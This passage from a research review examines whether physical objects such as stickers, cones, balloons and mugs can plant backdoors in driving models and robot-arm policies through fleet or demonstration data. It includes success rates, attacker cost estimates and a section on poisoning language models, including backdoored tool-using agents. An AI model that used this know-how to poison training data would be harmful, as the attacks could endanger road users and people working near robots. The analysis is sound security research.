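where $p$ was randomly 0 or 1. The changes imitated different distances, viewing angles, rotations of the head and light levels, and added random noise.

The researchers then photographed people wearing real triggers in easy conditions and in what they call complex scenes. They repeated each test with five targets, using 20 photographs per test. The table gives the average success rates.

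| Trigger | Easy conditions, without simulated changes | Easy conditions, with simulated changes | Complex scenes, without simulated changes | Complex scenes, with simulated changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square on the forehead | 91% | 99% | 5% | 78% |
| Triangle on the forehead | 96% | 97% | 11% | 82% |
| Black-framed glasses | 96% | 100% | 9% | 79% |
| Square on the chin | 87% | 97% | 10% | 75% |

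Success in easy conditions therefore did not reliably predict success in complex scenes. Adding more poisoned photographs alone did not solve the problem. In a separate test with one target and 50 poisoned photographs, the success rate in complex scenes was 15% without the simulated changes and 90% with them. Because the complex scenes combined several difficulties, the results don't show whether distance, angle or light caused most of the failures.

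A scene-only attacker can't alter the poisoned samples during training, but might still get some of the same benefit, because developers commonly apply random changes to all their training images to make a model more reliable. Wenger and colleagues, for example, flipped, shifted and rotated both clean and poisoned photographs. A real object would also appear in fleet recordings at different distances and in different weather. But very strong random changes to the images can destroy a small trigger, as Shejwalkar and colleagues found in their experiments with automatic labels.

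### Tests with real objects on roads

Tests with real cones, mud, footballs and balloons show how a backdoor behaves outside edited images. In three of the main papers, the attacker has at least access to the training data. The researchers trained the models on edited images and used real objects only when they tried to activate the backdoor.

Han and colleagues attacked lane detection with two traffic cones, one standing and one lying on its side, placed close together in the next lane. They chose this arrangement because cones are common on roads but this combination did not appear in the traffic datasets they inspected. They assume the attacker is a dishonest data supplier or annotation company. In one version of the attack, they added the cones to between 20 and 100 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images (0.6% to 2.8%) and redrew the lane lines to point the wrong way.

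The error is the angle between the correct direction of travel and the direction implied by the detector's output. On 50 edited test images with the cones, the four poisoned detectors were wrong by an average of 18.5° to 25.7°. Detectors trained on clean data were wrong by 0.8° to 3.1° on the same images, so the cones alone did not cause the large errors. The attack also worked on the detector that shrank its input to 320×180 pixels, which suggests that objects as large as cones can stay recognisable after heavy resizing.

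In another version, Han and colleagues used resizing to hide the attack. They changed a photograph of a right-hand bend so slightly that a person would still see the bend without cones. When the developer's software shrank the file, it became an image of a left-hand bend with cones, but its label still described the right-hand bend. The attack produced average errors of 21.3° to 34.9° on edited test images. It requires precise changes to individual pixels, so nobody could carry it out by arranging objects beside a road.

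The researchers then put real cones in a parking area and on a road, and tested the backdoored models on a small unmanned vehicle and a Baidu Apollo car. In one test the small vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn and ran into roadside trees. This shows that a real object can activate the backdoor and affect a moving vehicle. But the paper presents its road results as pictures and videos, without a count of attempts or a success rate, so readers can't tell how often the attack failed.

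Liao and colleagues' backdoor attack on lane detectors had a success rate of 57% in photographs of real cones, compared with about 74% when software added the cones to ordinary daytime images. They took 100 photographs of two types of cone, by day and by night, in four closed-road environments. Their attacker has the original training data and knows which lane detector the victim will use. They poisoned 10% of the training images by using an image generator to add cones or mud where the detector was most sensitive to changes.

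When the researchers used software to alter the 100 photographs, the attack's success rate fell to 45% with rain, 48% with blur and 49% with objects blocking the view. They call these drops slight, although rain cut the rate by about a fifth. With 50 real examples of mud, the rate was 62%.

For attacks that shift the lanes, the paper defines success as the share of points along the lane lines that the model places within 20 pixels of the attacker's chosen position. If the researchers scored the 100 real photographs the same way, the 57% is a share of points, not photographs, and the attack may have only partly worked in some of them. They give no result for an unpoisoned detector on these photographs, so the cones themselves may have caused a few of the errors.

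In *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested a model that describes the safe action to take, given an image of a road scene. Their attacker supplies the finished model to a car company and so controls all of its training. The researchers used an image-editing model to add objects such as balloons to 3,000 photographs from the nuScenes driving dataset, and a language model to rewrite the answers to recommend sudden braking or acceleration. They then trained the driving model on these examples and 3,000 normal ones.

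The real test used 25 photographs of traffic cones, 25 of footballs and 100 of people holding red balloons, some taken for the test and others found online. With LLaVA-1.5, a publicly available vision-language model, the balloon produced advice to accelerate 92% of the time. The model failed more often in complicated scenes, such as one with many bicycles.

The football worked more often in these photographs than in edited images, while the cone worked less often. This may be because the photographers chose how large and how central each object was, which a car's camera can't do. The cone's reported 70% success rate is puzzling, because 70% of 25 photographs is 17.5. The researchers may have questioned the model more than once per photograph or used a different number of images. The model only gave advice in text, so the test didn't show that a car would have accelerated.

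| Study and trigger | Model | Training images | Real test scenes | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues: two cones | Four lane detectors | Edited | Parking area and road, with two vehicles | Not reported |
| Liao and colleagues: cones | LaneATT, a lane detector | Edited | 100 photographs from four closed-road environments | 57%; 45–49% with simulated rain, blur or obstruction |
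| Liao and colleagues: mud | Lane detector | Edited | 50 samples | 62% |
| Ni and colleagues: cone | LLaVA-1.5 | Edited | 25 photographs | 70% for braking, 65% for acceleration |
| Ni and colleagues: football | LLaVA-1.5 | Edited | 25 photographs | 92% for both |
| Ni and colleagues: red balloon | LLaVA-1.5 | Edited | 100 photographs | 70% for braking, 92% for acceleration |

*CIS-BA* (2025) reports better results on real video by using the spatial relationship between objects as the trigger, rather than one object's appearance. Attacks on two object detectors succeeded almost every time in four videos with varied conditions. In two more videos, with steeper angles and longer distances, the success rate was about 5% lower. A spatial relationship may survive blur and distance better than a printed pattern, because the model only has to detect the objects and their positions. But six videos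 cover few of the roads and weather conditions a fleet would encounter.

A trigger can also travel on another vehicle. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), which studies models that assign a category to every pixel, discusses attaching a printed pattern to the back of a red car so that the victim sees it when approaching. This is a proposal, not the result of a road test. If both cars travel at the same speed, the pattern would blur less than a roadside sticker. However, at 50 km/h with a two-second gap, a sticky note on the car ahead would be about 6 pixels wide in the earlier example.

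*BadDreamer* (2026) uses a much larger trigger, a delivery rider in yellow, to attack models that predict how a driving scene will develop on video. The researchers inserted the rider into training clips and adjusted the brightness, contrast and reflections to match sunny, cloudy, rainy and night-time scenes. This was meant to keep the model from linking the backdoor to one kind of light. A real rider would look right without these adjustments, but the attacker would need the fleet to film the rider in enough different conditions.

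## How many recordings would the attacker need, and would the fleet keep them?

An attacker who controls the labels may need only a few hundred poisoned samples, even in a very large training set. There is too little evidence to estimate the number for attacks that use real objects with correct labels. A fleet that records a whole country would probably keep only a few recordings of any one attacker's stickers. The attack looks more practical against a model that a developer retrains on data from one district or one building.

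### Why share and number give different answers

Suppose 300 poisoned images are enough to plant a backdoor when the training set has 100,000 images, or 0.3% of the set. The developer then expands the set to 100 million images. If success depends on the percentage of poisoned images, the attacker now needs 300,000. If it depends on the absolute number, 300 are still enough, and a growing fleet makes the attack easier because more cars pass each sticker.

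Clean images don't automatically cancel out poisoned ones, because photographs of stop signs without the sticker don't train the model to ignore it. Correctly labelled photographs of stop signs with the same sticker would push the model towards ignoring it.

Clean images can even strengthen a backdoor. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found this in *Homeopathic Learning* with a small network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all "7". When they tested the patch on the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, the network answered "7" 9.8% of the time. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, this rose to 60.5%.

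In the first training set, every digit from 0 to 4 had a wrong label, so the network could learn to predict those labels from the digits alone. Once clean digits were included, only the patch distinguished the wrongly labeled images from the others. Ordinary stop signs could help a model learn to respond to a sticker in the same way, but only if the signs with stickers have wrong labels.

### What image models show

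The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. They trained models to match photographs with captions, and poisoned the data by adding a small patch to some photographs and giving them captions that described something else. With 300 poisoned images in a set of 3 million (0.01%), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time.

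They then varied the size of the training set. With 300 poisoned images, the attack worked about equally well whether the set contained 50,000 images or 3 million. With 75, it worked until the set reached about a million images and then weakened. The attack seems to need a minimum number of poisoned images, which may rise somewhat as the dataset grows. For this comparison they measured the similarity the model assigned to pairs of images with the patch, because counting wrong answers would have required training far more models.

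The patch was always in the same corner. When Carlini and Terzis put it in random positions, 75 poisoned images had almost no effect, but with more than about 300, random positions worked better than a fixed one. A moving car films a sticker in many positions, so a few recordings may have less effect than the same number of edited images.

*Universal Backdoor Attacks* (2023) seems to suggest the opposite. With 12,000 poisoned images, its attack success rate fell from 99.73% to 47.31% as the dataset grew from about 2,000 categories to 6,000, and a simpler attack fell from 99.98% to 0.02%. However, both attacks try to let the attacker target any category. The 12,000 images came to about six per category in the smallest dataset and two in the largest, so the results may mean that each link between a trigger and a category needs its own minimum number of poisoned images.

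The poisoned share of a dataset is also a poor guide, on its own, to whether an attack will succeed. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) enlarged the dataset while keeping 1% of it poisoned. A backdoor attack with edited images and correct labels succeeded 4% of the time with 200 poisoned images out of 20,000, and 92% of the time with 500 out of 50,000. The success rate of another attack, which aims at a single test image and needs no trigger, fell from 100% with five poisoned images to 26% with 500.

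Even 500 poisoned samples do not guarantee that an attack will work. One backdoor attack with 500 poisoned images succeeded 86% of the time in its original set-up, but 1% of the time when Schwarzschild and colleagues normalised the data and randomly flipped and cropped the training images, as many developers do.

If the poisoned images are correctly labelled, the fraction of the target class that is poisoned probably also matters, because every clean image of that class helps the model recognise it without the trigger. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), poisoning 10% of the target class gave a success rate of 48.18% with Barni and colleagues' wave pattern and 1.78% with Turner and colleagues' method. Digitally optimised patterns, such as Zeng and colleagues', need far fewer samples, and *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024) reports a success rate of 60.79%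 with 25 samples.

This would make rare signs easier targets. If a developer has a million images of signs and only 500 show a particular warning sign, 50 recordings of that sign with a sticker are 10% of that sign's images but only 0.005% of the whole dataset. None of these experiments kept the number of correctly labelled poisoned images fixed while adding clean images, which would settle the question for this kind of attack.

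### Why 250 documents may not mean 250 photographs

The claim that a small, fixed number of poisoned samples is enough became widely known through *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The researchers trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text. Each poisoned document began with normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

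Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the attacker used 250 documents, but not when the attacker used 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The pattern was similar when existing models received further training with between 1,000 and 100,000 clean examples.

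The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the task. *SilentCall* (2026) studied backdoors in language models that operate software tools. In 161 training runs, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up almost half the data. Success became common at about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended on each run's random starting conditions.

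These attacks resemble mislabelled photographs more than correctly labelled ones. Nothing in an ordinary document predicts that gibberish will follow, so the model has to use the trigger. In a correctly labelled photograph, the model can recognise a yield sign without the sticker. More clean data could make poisoning with such photographs harder, because the better the model recognises yield signs, the less the sticker improves its predictions. The attacker might then need more samples as the dataset grows.

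The attacker in the language-model experiments can also write any poisoned text and repeat the trigger exactly, but a sticker appears with a different size, sharpness and colour from one recording to the next.

Model size is a less convincing reason for doubt. A car's computer can't run a very large model, and Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the extra clean data they train on. But Carlini and Terzis reliably planted backdoors in image models with only 30 million parameters, although they never succeeded with 1 million.

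Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages. A backdoor triggered by stickers might weaken in the same way if a developer continued training after the stickers were gone. This would be less likely if the developer kept reusing old recordings, as the researchers with the library robot did.

### An estimate of how many recordings survive

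For a scene-only attacker, the number of poisoned samples depends on how many the fleet records and keeps:

$$\text{kept recordings}=\text{sites}\times\text{fleet passes per site}\times\text{share kept}$$

With 50 sites, 200 passes at each and 0.1% of passes kept, the developer ends up with 10 recordings. All three inputs are illustrative.

Published mileage figures give a rough idea of how often a fleet would pass a given point. Serve Robotics' delivery robots collect about 1 million miles of data a month, according to the NVIDIA case study described earlier. If they covered 5,000 miles of pavement evenly, they would pass each point 200 times a month. Tesla's 9 billion miles of supervised driving, spread evenly over 4 million miles of road (roughly the length of the US public road network), would amount to 2,250 passes of each point. Real traffic is much less even, and an attacker could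 choose busy streets, so the number of passes may not be the main limit on the attack.

The share of recordings that a fleet keeps is much harder to estimate. A limited search found no published figure for any fleet, and the share could differ by a factor of 100 or more between a sticker and an object lying in the road.

The table shows how many sites the attacker would need to match the number of poisoned samples in three successful experiments: the pasted glasses of Chen and colleagues, the patches of Carlini and Terzis, and the edited images that Schwarzschild and colleagues tested. The site counts are based on an assumed 200 passes per site, with each kept recording counted as one sample.

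| Samples to match | 1% of passes kept | 0.1% kept | 0.01% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57, pasted glasses with wrong labels | 29 sites | 285 sites | 2,850 sites |
| 300, patches with wrong captions | 150 sites | 1,500 sites | 15,000 sites |
| 500, edited images with correct labels | 250 sites | 2,500 sites | 25,000 sites |

These figures probably understate how many recordings an attacker would need, because all three experiments used edited images and two used wrong labels. Each recording contains many frames, which could lower the number needed. But frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so ten of them help the attacker much less than ten separate recordings.

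### From 37 traffic lights to 100,000 junctions

In the billboard experiment described earlier, from *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020), billboards at three of 37 traffic lights, or 8%, were enough to mislead the classifier. To affect a fleet that covers 100,000 junctions, an attacker would need about 8,100 billboards if the share of lights matters, but only three if the number of sites matters.

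Counting images gives an estimate in between. The retraining set had 37,200 images, so three lights would account for about 3,000 of them if the images were evenly distributed. If each recording the fleet kept supplied 14 usable frames, as in the earlier example of a car approaching a sign, the attacker would need about 215 recordings. That would take about 1,100 sites if each site got 200 passes and the fleet kept recordings of 0.1% of them.

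Patel and colleagues didn't vary the size of the town, so their results fit all three calculations. Their images were also highly repetitive. The simulated car recorded 60 frames a second, so 3,000 images cover only 50 seconds of footage. A real developer would be unlikely to keep so many nearly identical frames.

An attacker needs far fewer billboards when a developer retrains a model for one area, as in the simulation. In a district with 37 lights, three billboards are enough to reach 8%, whichever measure is right. The attack still worked when Patel and colleagues retrained only the last layers of the network, which is a common way to adapt a model with less computation. With 18 lights poisoned, accuracy fell to 73.7%, compared with 62.4% when they retrained every layer.

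The effect also spread to lights that had no billboard during training. With three lights poisoned, accuracy was 77% when the test billboards stood at the original locations and 85% when they stood elsewhere. The attacker could therefore remove the original billboards and use the backdoor elsewhere in the district, although less reliably.

A warehouse could be an even smaller target. Its robots might pass the same shelf hundreds of times a day, so one sticker could appear in many recordings and in a large share of the total. But the public usually can't enter, so the attacker would have to be a visitor, a delivery driver or someone else with a reason to be there. If the developer combined recordings from many warehouses, the sticker's share would fall again.

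### How selection can help or hurt the attacker

A developer who can't afford to label everything may use active learning, in which the current model helps choose the recordings that people will label next. A common method is to choose those about which the model is least certain. One measure of uncertainty is entropy,

$$H(x)=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model gives to answer $k$ for image $x$. A sign that the model considers 99% likely to be "yield" and 1% likely to be "stop" has an entropy of 0.06. If the model is evenly divided between the two, the entropy is 0.69, and the developer is more likely to select the image.

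Zhi, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker can exploit this in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025). They started with trained classifiers and a pool of distorted images that the classifiers had got wrong. The attacker edited 0.5% of the pool without changing any labels, and the developer then selected a tenth of the pool for labelling and training. The table shows the results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with Barni and colleagues' wave pattern as the trigger.

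| How the developer selects images | Poisoned images selected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.6% | 14.6% |
| By entropy | 29.1% | 29.7% |
| By entropy, after the attacker makes the images more uncertain | 89.4% | 43.7% |

Selection by entropy doesn't always favour poisoned images. With another trigger on pictures of clothing, it picked only 2.0% of them, while random selection picked 12.8%. On photographs of house numbers, it picked 85.4%, while random selection picked 13.0%. The attacker hadn't tried to raise the model's uncertainty in either test.

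The attacker in these experiments could edit files and had a copy of the model. The attacker also chose images the model was already unsure about, then raised that uncertainty further. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images with a different model from the developer's, the images lost their advantage over random selection. These results therefore show a possible weakness, but not a method that would work for an attacker who can only place objects in the scene.

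The developer has little reason to select a recording of a yield sign that is still easy to recognise with the sticker on it. The recording is more likely to be selected if the sticker makes the model uncertain, and the results of *Wicked Oddities* suggest that images that are hard to classify also make better poisoned samples. But if the same sticker makes the model uncertain about a stop sign, the developer will select that recording too. If an annotator then labels the sign "stop", the recording becomes the counterexample that most weakens the backdoor.

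Upload rules can also either hinder or help the attacker, because provoking hard braking beside the sticker could raise the share of recordings kept. If that share rose from 0.1% to 5%, the 50 sites would produce 500 recordings rather than 10.

Removing duplicates would then cancel most of the gain. A developer who kept only one recording from each place would reduce the 500 to 50. The same rule hardly matters in the original example, where the chance of getting at least one recording from a site is

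$$1-(1-0.001)^{200}\approx 18\%.$$

The 10 recordings would come from about nine of the 50 sites, so the developer would discard only about one of them. An attacker gains more from adding sites than from producing many recordings at one site.

Removing ordinary recordings can also increase the attacker's share of the training data. Suppose a developer has 100,000 recordings of yield signs, 10 of which show the sticker, and cuts the set to 2,000 varied examples. If all 10 are kept because they look unusual, their share of the class rises from 0.01% to 0.5%. Balancing the number of clips per scenario, as NVIDIA's developers did for *Alpamayo-R1*, could have this effect if the attacker's scenes fell into a rare category.

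### Why web-scraped data are easier to poison

An attacker who wants to poison web images has much better information, because many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses and developers download the pictures later. The attacker can buy an abandoned domain on the list and put different pictures there. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, would cost about $60.

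That is about 40,000 images, and the attacker can choose both the pictures and the web pages around them. If a fleet passes each site 200 times and keeps 0.1% of its recordings, an attacker would need to put stickers at 200,000 sites to get 40,000 recordings kept.

An attacker can also time edits to Wikipedia, which releases downloadable copies of its text on a predictable schedule. Editing a page just before a copy is made leaves volunteers little time to correct it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from the same 2023 work that such an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a collection of text for training language models.

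Duplicate removal is a weaker obstacle on the web than in a fleet. Carlini and Terzis note that tiny random changes to an image defeat software that looks for exact copies. Two cars' recordings of the same sticker already differ that much, but a fleet developer can still match them by GPS position.

An attacker could also partly predict where mapping cars and robotaxis will go. Mapping companies sometimes announce which regions their cars will visit and roughly when, so an attacker might need to leave stickers up for only a few weeks. A mapping car may also record every street it drives along. If it passed 50 sites once each and the company kept everything, that would produce 50 recordings, five times as many as in the original example. But the company might use those pictures only to make maps.

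Robotaxi companies tell customers which areas they serve, and their cars return to the same streets every day, so an attacker can easily choose sites that will get many passes. A model adapted to a single city would bring the attacker closer to the 37-light simulation. But the attacker can't tell from the service area which passes the company keeps or when it next trains a model. Anyone can download a public list of image addresses and check that a poisoned picture is on it, but an attacker who puts up a sticker has no comparable way to check whether the company kept a recording of it.

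## Are robots that learn from demonstrations easier to poison this way?

Robots that learn from demonstrations are easier to poison for an attacker who can contribute a few recordings, but probably not for one who can only place objects. The training set for one task may be so small that one or two poisoned demonstrations change what the robot does. But the successful attacks with physical objects also put the wrong movements into the data, and an attacker who can only place objects could do that only by influencing the person who guides the robot.

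### Movements as labels

A demonstration pairs camera images with the movements a person commands, usually by remote control. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, describe each movement of a robot arm with seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its rotation, and one for opening or closing it. In behavioural cloning, the model learns to predict these numbers from the images and, in many systems, a written instruction. As with recorded driving, nobody needs to label the objects in the images.

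A wrong movement can be harder to spot than a wrong label on a sign. Zhou and colleagues point out that a robot can complete a task along many different paths, so there is no single correct answer to check the data against. A reviewer would probably notice an arm picking up the wrong object, but might think a dropped screw was an ordinary mistake.

Robot cameras are also often close to the workspace, which helps the attacker because small objects look larger. In an image 640 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, a mug 8 cm wide and 60 cm away covers about 74 pixels. The sticky note in the earlier road example covered 16 pixels at 10 metres, in a much larger image. If the camera is fixed, a mug in the same place also looks much the same in every demonstration.

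### Where the demonstrations come from

Developers often start with a model trained on a large general collection. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes two such collections. The one for RT-1, a 2022 robot model, contains more than 130,000 demonstrations, recorded by 13 robots over 17 months. That averages roughly 20 per robot per day, so an object left beside one robot for a day would appear in about 0.015% of the set. Open X-Embodiment pools about a million demonstrations from 21 institutions and 22 types of robot. A developer who downloads it depends on how carefully each institution checked its own recordings.

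The developer then adapts the general model to a particular task, often with far fewer examples. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks, has 50 demonstrations per task. If an attacker adds one poisoned demonstration to those 50, it makes up about 2% of the task's data. In RT-1's data, 2% would be 2,600 demonstrations.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* that companies are deploying learning-based arms in homes, logistics and healthcare, and that demonstrations may come from remote operators or crowdsourced workers. If demonstrations are recorded at such sites, a guest, cleaner or delivery driver might be able to leave an object in view of the camera.

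Leaving the object in place permanently would achieve little. An object that appears in every demonstration doesn't help the model predict the operator's next movement, because it is present whatever the operator does. The attacker needs the object to be present when the operator makes one movement and absent when they make another.

### Common objects as triggers on factory arms

Zhang and colleagues tested backdoors on two commercial arms, a FANUC LR Mate 200iD and an xArm 6. In one task, the arm sorted grey and black screws into separate containers. In the other, it collected items from a table and placed them on a tray according to colour. The triggers were objects common in industrial workspaces, placed away from the items the arm was handling.

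The researchers poisoned five demonstrations, or 10% of the set. In each, they added the trigger and changed only one segment of the recorded movement so that the task would fail. In the runs they show, the arm dropped a black screw or a roll of blue solder wire while lifting it. They don't say whether the trigger used in training was a real object or was added to the recorded images.

| Arm and task | Task completed, no trigger | Attack worked, trigger present |
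|---|---|---|
| FANUC, sorting screws | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| FANUC, collecting items | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| xArm, sorting screws | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| xArm, collecting items | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The attack worked in 36 of 40 runs overall. The researchers conclude that poisoning did not harm normal performance, but they give no results for a model trained on clean data. Without those results, it is also impossible to say how often the trigger object alone would have disrupted the task, although it seems unlikely to have caused the same failure in most runs.

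They then tried two defences on the sorting task, with five triggered runs for each setting. After further training on clean data, the attack still worked in four runs, and in three with the largest amount of data. The arm did not complete its proper task in any of these runs.

The other defence works while the robot is running. It uses clean demonstrations to identify which parts of the image matter for the task, then looks for other regions that strongly influence the model and removes suspicious ones before the model chooses a movement. With this defence, the attack worked in one of five runs, and the arm completed its task in all five. The paper doesn't explain how one run could be both a successful attack and a completed task.

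On a small computer suited to factory use, the filter slowed the arm only slightly, from 32 task cycles in ten minutes to 29. But the filter leaves task-related regions untouched, so it could miss a sticker on a screw box or on the arm itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest such a trigger might be less reliable because the moving arm would often hide it.

### Making the robot carry out a different task

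Zhou and colleagues' GoBA attack is meant to make a robot complete a different task from start to finish, whereas dropping a screw requires only one wrong movement. The attacker publishes a poisoned dataset online, without controlling the training or knowing which model a developer will use.

All the GoBA results come from LIBERO's simulated tasks. Human operators used a 3D mouse to record 12 malicious demonstrations for each task. The written instruction, such as to put a tin of soup in a basket, stayed the same, but the scene also contained a box with a toxic warning label. The operator ignored the soup, picked up the box and put it on the right side of the table. This is equivalent to a dirty-label attack, because the recorded actions don't match the instruction.

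With 10% of the demonstrations poisoned, the attacker's task succeeded in 97.0% of triggered runs on π0 and 58.4% on OpenVLA, both publicly available vision-language-action models. In a further 37% of OpenVLA's runs, the arm tried to move the box but didn't finish. Without the box, performance stayed about the same or improved slightly. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors while a robot is running, shows a poisoned arm approaching, grasping and carrying the box in an orderly way, so its movement alone might not look faulty.

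The trigger's size mattered less than the road experiments suggest. When Zhou and colleagues used a packet of cookies as the trigger, OpenVLA completed the attacker's task 49.3% of the time with the full-sized packet and 52.0% with one shrunk to 0.1% of its volume, or a tenth of its width. But a model usually responded only to the size it had seen in training, which favours an attacker who can bring back the same object.

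Clutter could cause more trouble. Adding a second packet lowered the success rate from 62.3% to 55.0%, and adding a third near the original lowered it to 27.2%. The arm sometimes moved back and forth between packets, or picked up the right one and then stopped.

The backdoor's success also depended on how many demonstrations were poisoned per task. In a separate comparison, its success rate was 84.9% with 10% of demonstrations poisoned and 66.5% with 2%, or one per task. At 1%, only half the tasks had a poisoned demonstration, and the overall rate fell to 22.9%. The backdoor worked only in those tasks, where its success rate was about 46%, so an attacker could not count on it spreading to other tasks.

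A developer could catch some of these demonstrations before training. Zhou and colleagues compared where the arm finished in each recording. This separated all the malicious demonstrations from the clean ones when the operator had put the object in a new place, but it wasn't reliable when the operator had put the wrong object in the usual basket.

### How well GoBA works at a 1% rate

In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) retested GoBA with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned and compared it with their own attack. They used four models and four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 500 triggered runs for each combination. The attacker's goal was to make the robot pick up the trigger object and put it on a plate. The table gives the average for each model.

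| Model | GoBA: attacker's task completed | Huang and colleagues' attack: attacker's task completed | GoBA: original task failed | Clean model with the object present: original task failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7.7% | 75.3% | 94.2% | 32.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 17.2% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 5.8% |
| π0 | 13.3% | 78.3% | 73.3% | 8.7% |
| π0.5 | 13.9% | 80.3% | 73.9% | 5.9% |

At this rate, GoBA therefore rarely got the robot to complete the attacker's task, but it still stopped the robot from doing its job in most runs. In the cases Huang and colleagues examined step by step, the arm nearly always approached the trigger object and usually failed later. On OpenVLA-OFT, the share of runs still on course for the attacker's task fell by about 50 percentage points between lifting the object and letting go of it. An attacker needs much less data to disrupt a robot than to redirect it.

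Their own attack assumes much more access. The attacker has the model and uses it to find the most effective colour pattern, size and position for the trigger object. The attacker also controls training, and trains one set of added weights on clean demonstrations and another on poisoned ones, then merges both into the model. This keeps the many clean examples from overwriting what the model learns from the few poisoned ones.

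The design of the object contributed more than the special training. In one group of tasks on OpenVLA-OFT, the full method succeeded 86.4% of the time. The success rate fell to 20.4% with an ordinary-looking trigger, but only to 68.8% with the optimised trigger and a single set of added weights for all the data. An attacker who doesn't control the training might therefore still benefit from a carefully designed object, but they would need a suitable model to design it with and demonstrations containing the wrong movements.

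Huang and colleagues also tested the attack on a real arm, an AgileX PiPER, with two poisoned demonstrations and 200 clean ones for each of four tasks. The trigger was an extra blue cup, which the arm was meant to put on a white plate. It did so in 46 of 80 triggered runs (57.5%), and the rates for individual tasks ranged from 40% to 70%.

The arm often failed even without the cup. The poisoned model completed 48 of 80 runs (60%), compared with 50 of 80 for a clean one. With the cup, the poisoned model failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 runs, but it would probably have failed many of those anyway. Even so, it put the cup on the plate far too often for accidental failures to explain. Two demonstrations per task can be enough to poison a real robot arm, at least when the attacker also controls the training.

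### When the recorded movements are correct

An attack that left the recorded movements unchanged would be much closer to what an outsider could do. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack in a simple car-racing game. The demonstrations came from a program that had already learned to play the game. At each step, the car could accelerate, brake, turn left, turn right or do nothing.

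The researchers added a red square, three pixels wide, to the corner of some training images in which the recorded action was to accelerate. When they poisoned 5% of the acceleration images, or 2.31% of the whole training set, the model chose to accelerate in 96% of test images with the square, compared with 31% without it. Its average score in normal play was almost unchanged, at 839 points instead of 841.

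This worked far better than correctly labelled stickers or sunglasses did in most of the earlier experiments. One reason may be that the right action is often less obvious than the name of a sign. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the square helps the model when it would otherwise be uncertain. If the model gives "accelerate" a probability of 0.6, its cross-entropy loss is 0.51, about 50 times the loss for the easily recognised yield sign in the earlier example. Learning the extra cue can therefore reduce the loss much more.

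Once the model had learned the square, it could also override clear evidence for a different action. The researchers showed the square at 100 moments when the model was confident about another action, and the average score fell from 833 to about −4,700, although results varied widely. The score fell only to 795 when they showed it at 100 random moments.

But the researchers edited the square into the images, and only into those with the action they wanted. A real mug on a workbench stays in view while the arm approaches a part, grasps it, lifts it and lets go, so its presence doesn't predict any one of those movements. To reproduce the experiment in a real room, the attacker would need a cue that appeared and disappeared in time with the operator's actions, much like the billboards synchronised with traffic lights.

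An attacker could more easily make an object coincide with a choice that lasts for a whole demonstration. Suppose an operator can put parts in either of two identical bins, and a visitor manages to place a mug on the bench mainly when the operator uses the left one. Nothing else in the images predicts the choice, so the model might learn to use the left bin when the mug is present. However, the attacker could exploit only choices that operators already make, and most of those would be harmless.

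### What an outsider could get the operator to do

None of these experiments changed only the scene. To create a more harmful backdoor without editing anything, an attacker would have to place an object that makes the operator move the arm differently.

An attacker could put the object in the way. An operator who finds a box in front of the soup might move it aside with the arm before continuing. The recording would then resemble a GoBA demonstration, in which the instruction is unchanged but the arm picks up an unexpected object. GoBA's results suggest that even one such recording per task could have an effect. But an operator could just as easily remove the box by hand, and one who used the arm would normally finish the task afterward. The robot would then learn to clear an obstacle first, which the developer may well want. The attacker would gain only if moving that object was dangerous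 in another setting.

An object could also make a demonstration fail, for example if the arm hits it and drops a part. Making a robot drop things is useful to an attacker, and *AttackVLA* (2025) describes an existing backdoor, TabVLA, that makes a robot open its gripper whenever the trigger appears. However, a developer who wants a robot to imitate successful work has good reason to discard failed attempts. If developers keep them, as some fleets that learn from experience may, labeling them as failures could teach the model to avoid the movement.

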